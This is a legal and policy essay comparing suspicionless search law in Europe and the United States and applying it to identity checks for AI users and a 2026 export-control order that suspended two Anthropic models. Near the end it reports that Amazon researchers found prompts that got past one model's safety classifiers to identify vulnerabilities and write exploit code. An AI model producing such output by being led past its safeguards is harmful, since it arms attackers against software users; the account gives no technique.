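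The maximum period of an authorisation fell from 28 days to 14, and the police need the Home Secretary's permission to go beyond 48 hours, according to StopWatch's *Turning a spotlight on stop and search*. A submission about the reform, published by the Council of Europe, also mentions wider powers for ministers to cancel or vary an authorisation.

Section 47A's stricter test matters more than its halving of the period. Police could authorise searches month after month under section 44 on the basis of a general and continuing threat. An officer who wants another fortnight under section 47A must again suspect that an attack will happen and explain why the searches are necessary to prevent it. Police could still issue successive authorisations if they had the evidence each time, but they would need more than the fact that London is a likely target.

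### The search zone in Amsterdam

Two years after its judgment in *Gillan*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted searches without suspicion in *Colon v. the Netherlands* (2012). The mayor of Amsterdam had responded to a rise in violent crime by designating most of the old city centre as a security risk area in November 2002. A public prosecutor could order searches for weapons there. Ferdinand Colon refused to let police search him in February 2004, and a court fined him €150. After two appeals, his conviction stood but he no longer faced a penalty.

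The zone looks much like those under section 44. The mayor first designated it for six months, then repeatedly for a year at a time, and once tried to designate it for two years. By May 2009 it was on its seventh consecutive designation. But each search operation also required a separate order from the prosecutor, explaining why it was necessary, so no single authority could start a search. The order lasted at most twelve hours and could not be renewed. The elected city council could investigate how the mayor used the power, and anyone prosecuted for refusing a search could argue that the order was unlawful, which the criminal court then had to rule on.

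These safeguards satisfied the judges that the power was in accordance with the law. They then considered whether it was necessary and proportionate, which the court had not reached in *Gillan*, and gave great weight to evidence that the searches worked. Evaluators commissioned by the city found that incidents involving weapons in the centre fell by 34.7% between the winter of 2002/03 and the period from July 2005 to March 2006, compared with 6.6% across the police region outside the search zones. At first, officers found one weapon for every 28 people they searched.

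This evidence is much better than the evidence from London because it includes a comparison with places where police did not carry out the searches. It is still not conclusive, because the city was also using cameras and a weapons amnesty, and high crime rates often fall after a peak anyway. According to a second evaluation, incidents had risen by 6.4% in the parts of Amsterdam outside the zones, so some of the violence may have moved there. The yield also fell, to one weapon for every 52 people searched in the centre by 2006/07, though perhaps partly because fewer people were carrying weapons.

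A commentator for Strasbourg Observers, a blog on the court's case law, was struck by the role of effectiveness in the decision. Judges usually assume that a measure works and ask whether a milder one would do. In *Colon* the figures helped the government, but the same approach would hurt a government without any.

The decision does not clearly approve endless renewal. Colon's complaint about the quality of the law concerned only the lack of effective court control, particularly the lack of a judge's prior approval, so the judges did not need to decide whether seven designations in a row were too many.

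### Section 60 and the Roberts case

Section 60 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 lets British police search for knives and other weapons without suspecting the individual. The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Roberts) v Commissioner of Police* (2015) arose from a search made during gang fighting in Haringey, north London. After an attempted murder and two stabbings within a week, a superintendent authorised 17 hours of searches on 9 September 2010. He excluded six of the borough's wards and wrote down the intelligence behind his decision. That afternoon an officer searched the bag of Mrs Roberts, a 37-year-old support worker who had not paid her bus fare and was holding the bag tightly, and found no weapon.

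Mrs Roberts accepted that the search was proportionate, so the Supreme Court had to decide only whether the law adequately protected people against arbitrary use of the power. It held unanimously that the law did. An authorisation lasted at most 24 hours, and a senior officer could extend it only once, for another 24, which the judges noted made "rolling renewals" impossible. The authorising officer had to reasonably believe, based on evidence, that there was a danger of serious violence or that people were carrying weapons in the area. The constable had to explain the search and record the reasons, so a court could examine them later.

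The weak point in this reasoning is that many of the safeguards were not in section 60 itself. Section 60, like section 44, uses the word "expedient". The requirement to consider necessity came largely from a code of practice and the Metropolitan Police's own procedures. The Supreme Court pointed out that officers act unlawfully if they ignore a published policy. But a police force can rewrite its policy more easily than Parliament can amend an Act. Marks (2016), in *Unjustified assumptions*, also criticised the judgment by comparing section 60 with section 44.

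Short authorisations do not guarantee that police will use a power sparingly, either. In 2009/10, police in England and Wales carried out 118,446 searches under section 60, which survived in court, compared with 91,568 under section 44, which did not, according to Home Office figures in Statewatch's *UK*. Section 60 and the Dutch system differed from section 44 because officials had to give specific reasons for a short operation, and a court could examine those reasons afterwards.

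### Border checks inside the Schengen area

The 29 countries in the Schengen area have abolished routine checks on people at their shared borders. The Schengen Borders Code, an EU regulation, allows a country to bring the checks back temporarily when it faces a serious threat to public policy or internal security. Border guards can then check anyone who crosses, without suspecting them of anything.

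Before 2024, the code normally allowed a country to introduce checks for 30 days, or for as long as a foreseeable threat would last if that was longer. The country could extend them on the same grounds, taking account of anything new, up to a total of six months. A separate procedure allowed checks for up to two years if serious failures at the external border put the whole area at risk, but it required a recommendation from the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

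Austria introduced checks on its borders with Slovenia and Hungary in September 2015, as large numbers of refugees and migrants arrived. From May 2016 it relied on Council recommendations, which ran out in November 2017. It then continued the checks on its own authority through successive six-month orders, mainly citing migration within the EU and the security situation. In 2019 a traveller known in the case as NW challenged two checks at Spielfeld, on the road from Slovenia. The authorities had fined him €36 over one of the crossings.

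In April 2022, the CJEU held in *NW v Landespolizeidirektion Steiermark* that a country could keep border checks in place for at most six months in response to any one threat. It could start a new period only if it faced a new threat, and fresh evidence that the old threat continued was not enough. The judges left the Austrian court to decide whether there had been a new threat, but observed that Austria did not seem to have shown one since November 2017. If the checks were unlawful, Austria could not punish people for refusing to cooperate with them.

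The judges based their reasoning on free movement, as in the airline passenger case, and so read the exceptions narrowly. They also thought six months gave a country enough time to find other ways of dealing with the same threat, with help from its neighbours if necessary. A government that still depends on border checks after that has to explain why it has no alternative.

The Austrian government did face a real difficulty, though, because migration and terrorism do not disappear after six months. A government may fairly ask why it must give up a measure while the danger remains. Requiring a new threat also encourages officials to present an old one as new. Courts can correct this, but only slowly. The Bavarian Higher Administrative Court held in March 2025 that Germany had shown no new threat when it extended checks on the Austrian border in 2022, but that extension had ended more than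 two years before the ruling.

### The 2024 reform

The EU amended the code in July 2024 and gave governments much more time. For a foreseeable threat, a country may now introduce checks for up to six months and renew them, six months at a time, for a total of up to two years. If it can show a major exceptional situation in which the threat persists, it may add two more six-month periods, for a total of up to three years. Under the procedure for unforeseen threats, a country may introduce checks immediately, but for no more than three months.

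The longer limits come with more procedural requirements. A government must consider whether other measures, such as police checks near the border, would achieve the same aim. Once checks have lasted six months, it must supply a risk assessment with any further extension, and after twelve months the European Commission must give an opinion on whether they are necessary and proportionate. That opinion does not end the checks, so the Commission would still have to take the country to court, or a traveller would have to sue, as NW did.

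Ten countries had checks at some of their internal borders in January 2026: Austria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Slovenia and Sweden. Six of them (Austria, Denmark, France, Germany, Norway and Sweden) had first introduced such checks in 2015 or early 2016 and had kept them at one border or another for most of the decade since. The borders and the stated reasons changed, so this was not always the same measure. But commuters who cross the Øresund bridge from Denmark to Sweden have faced checks described as temporary for about ten years.

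### Renewing a measure and justifying it afresh

Officials who renew a measure tend to ask whether it is safe to stop. To justify it afresh, they have to ask whether today's evidence would be enough to introduce it if it had already ended. Signing a new authorisation does not ensure that they do this. Each section 44 authorisation was formally a new decision, which a minister then confirmed, and the power still applied in London after nearly nine years.

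Amsterdam's orders show how easily a government can find reasons to renew search powers. In June 2003 the mayor extended the search zone partly because violent crime had not fallen enough. A year later violent crime had fallen significantly, but he extended the zone again because police were still finding weapons. Each reason makes sense on its own, but together they mean that the zone would continue whether or not crime fell.

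A ninety-day identity check for an AI system would raise the same difficulty. If nobody attacks a hospital during that time, the government can say the check deterred attackers, while critics can say there were none to deter. An order can reduce this problem by stating at the outset what would end the check, such as a finding that outside testers can no longer get the model to help with such an attack.

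European law has no single rule on whether an old threat can justify a new period of checks. In *Steiermark*, the CJEU required a new threat to justify checks beyond six months. Two months later, in the airline passenger case, it allowed states to extend checks on all flights within the EU for as long as the terrorist threat persisted. The rulings differ largely because the Borders Code contained a fixed maximum period and the passenger data directive did not.

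A requirement to show a new threat would probably be too strict for AI, since a dangerous capability does not become harmless after ninety days. But the CJEU's point about time still has some force, because a developer can use those ninety days to improve its safeguards. A government that asks for a second period should have to explain what progress the developer made during the first.

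## Searches without suspicion and online age checks under the US Constitution

American judges have no general proportionality test like Article 52(1) of the EU Charter. How much they require the government to prove depends on the right at stake. A check on AI users could affect two rights. The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures", and it applies when, for example, a New York police officer wants to look into every tenth rucksack at a subway station. The First Amendment protects speech, which sometimes includes speaking and reading anonymously.

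### Searches for special needs

Officials normally need a reason to suspect someone before searching them. American courts make an exception for "special needs, beyond the normal need for law enforcement". Under this exception, the Supreme Court has allowed drug and alcohol tests for railway workers after accidents, and random drug tests for pupils who play school sports.

*MacWade v. Kelly* (2006), the ruling on the subway searches by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, explains how the exception works. Judges first check that the immediate purpose of the search is something other than collecting evidence of crime. They then weigh how important and immediate the government's interest is, how strong the person's claim to privacy is, how intrusive the search is and how well it works. European judges consider much the same factors but also ask whether a milder measure would do, whereas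 in these American cases the government need not choose "the least intrusive means". A library that checked cards at its front door would therefore not lose its case simply because it could have checked them only at the map room.

New York police announced the subway searches on 21 July 2005, the day of a failed attack on London's transport system and two weeks after bombers had killed more than 50 people there. Officers stood at a table near the turnstiles and searched passengers at a fixed rate, such as every fifth or tenth person. They opened only bags large enough to hold a bomb, usually for a few seconds, and did not read papers or ask for names. Anyone could refuse and leave the station. The subway carried about 4.7 million people on an average weekday, close to the number of users in the hospital example.

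### How well a check must work

The Supreme Court had already set a low standard for effectiveness in a case about drunk driving. One night in May 1986, police in Saginaw County, Michigan, set up a checkpoint to stop every vehicle and look for signs that the driver had been drinking. In 75 minutes, 126 vehicles came through, delayed by about 25 seconds on average. Police arrested two drivers, one of whom had driven through without stopping.

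The Michigan courts found such checkpoints generally ineffective and ruled against the police. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, six to three, in *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990). The majority held that officials who answer to voters should choose between reasonable methods, because they manage a limited number of police. The police had made two arrests among 126 vehicles, or about 1.6%, and an expert put the rate in other states at around 1%. The Court had previously upheld an immigration checkpoint where officers found people who had entered the country illegally in only 0.12% of vehicles.

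In dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens relied on a much larger sample. Maryland had stopped 41,000 motorists at 125 checkpoints and arrested 143 of them, or 0.3%. Alcohol-related accidents fell by 10% in a Maryland county with checkpoints and by 11% in a comparison county without them. Two counties are too few to prove that checkpoints fail, but unlike an arrest rate, the comparison is evidence about whether checkpoints prevent accidents.

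In *MacWade* the Second Circuit was even more deferential. The passengers argued that police had set up too few checkpoints to deter anybody and that the city's experts could not measure the effect. The court refused to analyse the number of checkpoints. It accepted testimony from three former or serving counter-terrorism officials that terrorists prefer predictable targets. It also held that the deterrent effect need not be quantified because successful deterrence leaves no data, an argument that defenders of section 44 could have made too.

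An identity check on AI users would still be hard to justify on this part of the balance. At the invented rate of one harmful user in 100,000, only 0.001% of the people checked would mean harm. A passport also wouldn't reveal a plan to attack a hospital, whereas an officer can smell alcohol during a 25-second stop and a bag search can reveal a bomb. The government would have to rely on deterrence, and it would need experts to explain why a request for a document would put off a determined attacker.

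### How real the danger must be

*Sitz* offers little guidance on emerging risks, because it concerned drunk driving, which was already killing more than 25,000 people a year. Georgia's drug tests for politicians raised the issue directly. A 1990 law required candidates for governor, the state legislature and some other offices to present a certificate showing they had passed a drug test. Three Libertarian Party candidates sued in 1994.

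In *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), the Supreme Court voted eight to one to strike down a Georgia law that required candidates for state office to pass a drug test. Georgia's lawyer admitted that the legislature had not acted on any fear or suspicion of drug use among state officials. The Court found no "concrete danger" and called the state's need symbolic. The test was also badly designed, because candidates could choose any date in the 30 days before they qualified for the ballot, and most drug users could stop in time.

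A government does not always have to wait for evidence of an existing problem, however. In 1989 the Court upheld drug tests for some customs officers although there was no record of widespread drug use among them. The danger was credible because these officers dealt with smugglers and their managers could not easily supervise them from day to day. In *Chandler* the justices distinguished that case and added that blanket searches "calibrated to the risk" may be reasonable where the risk to public safety is "substantial and real", as at airports.

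The Second Circuit applied this standard to New York's subway searches. The passengers pointed out that nobody had identified a specific threat. The judges did not require one, because police had uncovered plots against the subway in 1997 and 2004, and terrorists had recently bombed trains in Madrid, Moscow and London. An emerging risk can therefore justify a search before anyone knows when or where an attack will come, if the government can point to real events that make an attack likely.

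A laboratory test showing that a model can guide an attack on a hospital is much stronger evidence than Georgia had. It is weaker than New York's evidence because it shows only that someone could use the model this way, not that anyone has tried. If someone tried to attack hospitals in another country with a similar model, the evidence would be closer to New York's.

American judges are less concerned about when a check ends. Unlike the CJEU in its ruling on flights within the EU, the Second Circuit in *MacWade* did not require an expiry date or fresh evidence at regular intervals. After the ruling, a lawyer for the New York City Law Department described terrorism as a threat "with which we now live". If the danger is permanent, nothing in *MacWade* obliges the city to stop searching. The passengers' best hope would be a new lawsuit arguing that the risk was no longer substantial.

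### What the check is for

The Supreme Court held drug roadblocks in Indianapolis unconstitutional despite the serious danger of drugs and a good detection rate. Between August and November 1998, police there stopped 1,161 vehicles at six roadblocks while a dog sniffed around each one. Most stops took no more than three minutes. Police arrested 104 people, 55 of them for drug offences. The overall arrest rate was about 9%, more than five times the rate in *Sitz*.

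In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Supreme Court held the city's drug roadblocks unlawful because their primary purpose was to find evidence of ordinary crime. Unlike sobriety checkpoints, which remove an immediate danger from the road, the drug roadblocks used the road as a convenient place to look for offenders. The reasoning needed to uphold them would also have let police stop cars to investigate almost any offence. The Court rejected the city's argument that the roadblocks were lawful because officers also checked licences and looked for drunk drivers.

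The Court made an exception for emergencies, remarking that the Fourth Amendment would "almost certainly" allow an appropriately tailored roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack. The passengers in *MacWade* argued that this limited terrorism checkpoints to imminent attacks, but the Second Circuit treated the remark only as an example. Even an emergency check would still need to be appropriately tailored. If investigators know that someone is about to use an AI system against a particular hospital, they have strong grounds for an urgent check, but they may also know enough to limit it to certain accounts or places.

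The primary-purpose rule could be a problem for identity checks because they work largely by making misuse easier to trace. The government would call this deterrence, as New York did, but New York's officers looked only for explosives and could not record names. If police could use an AI developer's list of verified users to investigate fraud or drug dealing, the scheme would start to resemble the Indianapolis roadblocks. A law that limited the use of the names to preventing the specified attacks would be easier to defend.

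### Whether showing a passport is a search

The government might avoid this balancing test by arguing that a request for identification is not a search. *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006) gives that argument some support. A traveller refused to show identification at two California airports, and a federal appeals court rejected his Fourth Amendment claim because airline staff had only asked for a document and he was free to leave. An AI user is similarly free to close the page. But a compulsory live photograph and months of stored records would give the user a stronger argument that a search had occurred, particularly if officials could connect them to the user's conversations.

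Here too, collecting documents and handing them to the police are separate issues. *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned a city rule that made hotels keep records of their guests and show them to police on demand. The hotels did not challenge the duty to keep the records. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection power because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they were penalized for refusing it. A government that required AI developers to verify users would probably have to give them a similar chance before police could inspect the results. But *Patel* protected the hotels' interest in their own records, so it protects guests, and by analogy AI users, only indirectly.

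### Age checks for adult websites

Whether a law survives a First Amendment challenge depends largely on how strictly a court examines it. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises Congress, courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that regulate speech by its content. The government must then show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, a test close to the European one of necessity. Courts typically apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that regulate other aspects of speech, such as its time or place. Rational-basis review, the most lenient standard, requires little more than a sensible connection between the law and a legitimate aim.

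A 2023 Texas law requires commercial websites to verify that visitors are at least 18 if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Visitors can prove their age with government identification or transaction records. Website operators and others sued, and the trial judge, David Ezra, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement. Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech* quotes his finding that Texas had "more effective and less restrictive" ways to protect children. The appeals court applied rational-basis review and sided with Texas.

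In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three under intermediate scrutiny. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that states' power to keep children away from material that is obscene for them includes the ordinary means of enforcing it, such as asking for proof of age. Because adults have a right to see the material but not to avoid proving their age, he considered the burden on them incidental to a restriction on children.

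Once the Court chose intermediate scrutiny, Texas won fairly easily. Its law had to advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Texas did not have to choose the least restrictive method or cover every website where children might find such material. The majority also feared that strict scrutiny would endanger the age checks in ordinary shops that almost everybody accepts.

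Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, would have applied strict scrutiny. She regarded the Texas law as a direct burden on speech because it selects speech by its content and makes adults identify themselves before seeing material they have a constitutional right to see. She pointed to four earlier cases in which the Court had applied strict scrutiny to laws meant to protect children from sexual material. Thomas distinguished those cases because the laws in them had banned adults from the material too. Kagan wanted Texas to prove that no other method would protect children as well while burdening adults less, but she did not claim that the law was bound to fail that test.

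The disagreement is mainly about whether a burden counts as incidental when nearly everyone who bears it is exercising a protected right. *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content*, by the American free-speech group FIRE, criticised the majority for giving "partially protected speech" less protection than earlier rulings had. The criticism has merit, because Thomas reached the lower standard by defining the adults' right as already subject to an age check. His concern about shops is reasonable, but a shop assistant who glances at a driving licence does not normally keep a copy.

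### From adult websites to AI systems

*Paxton* applies poorly to a general-purpose AI system. Texas could lawfully keep children away from one kind of material, and the age check separated children from adults. The hospital example has no comparable group. The government cannot forbid any class of adults to get help with letters or homework, and checking passports does not separate attackers from other users. Calvert (2025) stresses how limited the decision is in *Understanding Why the Supreme Court's Ruling in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton Is Narrow*.

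A government would probably rely instead on *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned the video app in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied. They used intermediate scrutiny because the government was worried about China collecting Americans' data, not about particular videos. An identity check on every AI user would likewise not depend on what people write, and the government could give national security as its reason.

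This gives officials an incentive to screen everyone rather than a smaller group. If they demanded identification only from people who asked about breaking into computer networks, they would be selecting users by subject, which could trigger strict scrutiny. A universal check might receive more lenient review even though it burdens far more people. European law instead encourages governments to use targeted checks.

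The incentive is weaker than it first appears. Even under intermediate scrutiny, a universal check must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, and the government would have to explain why 4,999,950 harmless users should identify themselves. A targeted check could also escape strict scrutiny if it covered only help with committing a crime, which the First Amendment protects little or not at all. But requests for such help are hard to distinguish from those of a hospital's own security staff, who may ask almost identical questions for lawful reasons.

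### Speaking and reading without giving a name

Users have a better argument under older cases than under *Paxton*. In *Talley v. California* (1960), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that required handbills to carry the names of those responsible. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it ruled for Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for distributing unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The justices recognised that people may hide their names because they fear retaliation or want privacy.

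*Watchtower Bible and Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002) comes closer to screening before use. An Ohio village required people to register with the mayor's office before going door to door to promote a cause. Jehovah's Witnesses challenged the rule, and the Court ruled in their favour. The village said it wanted to prevent crime, but it had no evidence of a crime problem linked to canvassers, and the justices doubted that lacking a permit would stop criminals from knocking on doors. Both points would apply to an identity check for an AI system if it were introduced without evidence that attackers were using the system or would obey the rule.

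Readers also have some protection. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The justices reasoned that people would hesitate to put such a request on record. Someone who wants to ask an AI system about an abortion or a political movement may hesitate for the same reason if the developer holds a copy of their passport.

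These cases differ from screening AI users. Ohio's law required McIntyre to put her name on every leaflet, whereas an AI user would show a document to a company and could still publish anonymously. Ohio and Los Angeles also aimed their rules at public debate. A court might decide that a confidential check, with names kept apart from conversations, takes away much less anonymity. But *Watchtower* and *Lamont* suggest that registration can burden speech even if nobody else sees the name, so confidentiality helps the government's case but does not decide it.

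### Whether using a model is protected speech

All of this assumes that the First Amendment covers the use of an AI system. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that a model's output is speech, not conduct, and that treating it as conduct would let the government decide what AI systems may tell people. This argument doesn't require machines to have rights, because users have a right to receive information, just as a book is protected whether or not its reader ever meets the author.

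That argument is strongest when a model explains something. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* compares AI answers with a mushroom guide that led two readers to eat poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, partly because such lawsuits could discourage authors from sharing useful knowledge. But FIRE accepts that a model can also act as a companion or an agent, and that these functions may deserve different protection. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network is taking an action, even if it produces text in the process.

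In May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech, although she let the developer raise its users' right to receive speech. The issue was still in dispute in October 2026. *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) reports that a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University was opposing OpenAI's First Amendment defence in federal court. She says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack.

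On 13 April 2026, Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered OpenAI to suspend one man's account until at least 6 May. The man's former girlfriend had sued the company, claiming that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. The Gold Report's *Big Tech Takes a Surprising Stand for Free Speech*, a newsletter article critical of the order, says that OpenAI cited *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on sex offenders using social media. By this account, Kahn did not address the constitutional argument, and the man had no chance to speak. The order was temporary and concerned someone whom police had arrested on four felony counts, so it offers little support for restricting users whom nobody suspects.

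### Private checks and government pressure

These constitutional rules normally don't apply to a check that a company introduces for its own reasons. In *Chandler*, the Supreme Court described private drug testing as outside the Fourth Amendment. OpenAI or Anthropic can therefore ask users for a passport without proving a special need, although ordinary law still applies.

The government is responsible for a check required by a statute or by a direct order, such as the June 2026 order on foreign users of two Anthropic models. It is probably also responsible if officials approve each customer. Lawsuits can have a similar effect. FIRE points out that the First Amendment applies when a court imposes liability for speech, and it cites a count of nearly 100 cases against AI developers. But a company that screens users because it fears being sued has still made its own decision, and a user would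 struggle to hold the courts responsible for it.

The Fourth Amendment can apply to searches by private companies that the government encourages but does not require. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed but did not require railways to test employees who had broken certain safety rules. The Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment because the government had removed legal obstacles to the tests, made clear that it wanted them and sought access to the results. A safety agency would be in much the same position if it gave AI developers legal immunity for checking passports, urged them to start and asked for the data.

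First Amendment cases focus more on coercion. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not pressure private companies into punishing speech on their behalf. The NRA, a gun-rights group, had alleged that a New York regulator used her power over insurers to make them cut ties with it. Officials may lawfully try to persuade a company, so to tell persuasion from coercion, a court would look at the official's powers, the wording of the request and any threat attached to it.

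The government's treatment of Anthropic in early 2026 is an example of such a threat. The company refused to drop contract terms that stopped the Pentagon from using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked both measures, finding that they appeared to be "classic First Amendment retaliation" (Brown 2026, *Government Actions Against Anthropic Are 'Classic First Amendment Retaliation'*). Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier. Her order gave users no right of access, but it protected a developer's right to criticise the government, so a developer that officials punished for publicly opposing identity checks could make a similar claim.

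Users would find it harder to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people claimed that federal officials had pushed social media companies to remove their posts. They lost because they could not show that this pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, had probably caused the removals. The companies had begun to moderate such posts before many of their contacts with officials. Users of an AI system would face the same problem if its developer had already planned to check passports before an official called. They would have a much better case if the developer had publicly rejected the idea a week before the call.

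## The June 2026 order on foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The order had no end date and classified users by citizenship and residence, although the danger lay in what the models could do.

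### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was for the public and had safety classifiers that blocked requests for dangerous help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

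On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which relies mainly on unnamed sources. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said that at 1 p.m. the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but offering no details.

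Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. It required the company, "until further notice", to get a licence before providing either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. It came with a threat of criminal charges, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

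On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic said the organisations operated and defended critical infrastructure in the United States. Fable 5 remained unavailable until Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored it worldwide from 1 July.

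### Export control by private letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which American goods, software and technology need an export licence. It usually does this by publishing a rule, but it can also send one company a private letter, known as an "is informed" letter, that immediately requires a licence for certain transactions. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

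Export law can also apply to people inside the United States. If a company in Ohio shows controlled source code to a German engineer in its office, the law treats this as an export to Germany, known as a "deemed export". The rule does not cover lawful permanent residents of the United States. Lutnick used the rule in his letter to cover foreign users inside the country.

This rule probably does not cover someone typing questions into a chat window. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable 5 user receives none. The user gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that under three BIS advisory opinions,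 issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 and still on its website, remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought it had none.

The legal grounds cited in the letter were also a poor fit. One was a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter also applied to Canadians and Danes. The other was a statutory power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to ask Commerce whether it had followed the interagency and public-notice steps in the same statute (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

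The government's legal case had some merit. The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, wrote that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He suggested that a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop an attack tool.

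Commerce could also argue that access gives away something of the model itself, because a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that people can reverse-engineer compiled software too, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes it. Rozenshtein's theory could justify control over dangerous answers, but the letter covered the models as a whole, so it applied even to a Portuguese student's request for help with an essay.

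The order might well have failed the first step of the European tests, which requires a legal basis, because the published rules gave Anthropic's customers no reason to think that using a chatbot was an export. The opinions on BIS's website suggested that it was not.

### How a partial ban became a total one

Anthropic shut out all users because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It was already keeping the models from foreign adversaries, as Axios noted, but the order also covered citizens of allied countries and foreigners living in America, whose internet connections do not reveal their nationality.

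Even a passport would not have shown whether someone could lawfully use Fable 5, because foreign citizens with American permanent residence were allowed to use it but those on student visas were not. Anthropic would have needed to collect and check a second document from many users. Business customers were harder to screen because, as Greenberg Traurig pointed out, companies build models into internal tools and automated agents. A request may therefore come from a software account shared by forty engineers whose nationalities only their employer knows.

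The order would have been less restrictive if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, because American users could have kept the model by showing a document. Screening is usually more intrusive than open access. But once a government has ordered a company to exclude a group, open access is no longer an option, and a company that cannot identify the group has to exclude everybody.

This argument does not apply to the people the order was meant to exclude. A hospital's security team in Denmark would have lost Fable 5 whether or not Anthropic could check nationality. The breadth of the shutdown may also have helped to end it. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. If Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality on 12 June, Washington would have had less to lose by keeping foreigners out,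 and the ban might have lasted longer. A nationality check built to spare most users also makes another ban on foreigners easier to order.

### What the Amazon report proved

Amazon's researchers used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, mentioned a few minor, already known vulnerabilities but not the exploit code. The company mentioned the code in its fuller account on 30 June.

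Anthropic's main reply was that the technique gave an attacker nothing new. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Kimi's weights are public, so if these results are right, the order was unlikely to deny a foreign intelligence service anything in the report.

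Anthropic ran those tests itself, with its own product at stake, but some outsiders agreed. Anthropic shared the report with Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, who read it and told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions ordinary defenders ask. On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* counted 126 signatures at the time of writing. The letter described models of this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and argued that defenders needed them to repair old code before attackers exploited it.

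Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the order, criticized the letter because some signatories were now playing down capabilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, thought the letter's statements contradicted each other. He also noted that most defenders had no access to Mythos in any case.

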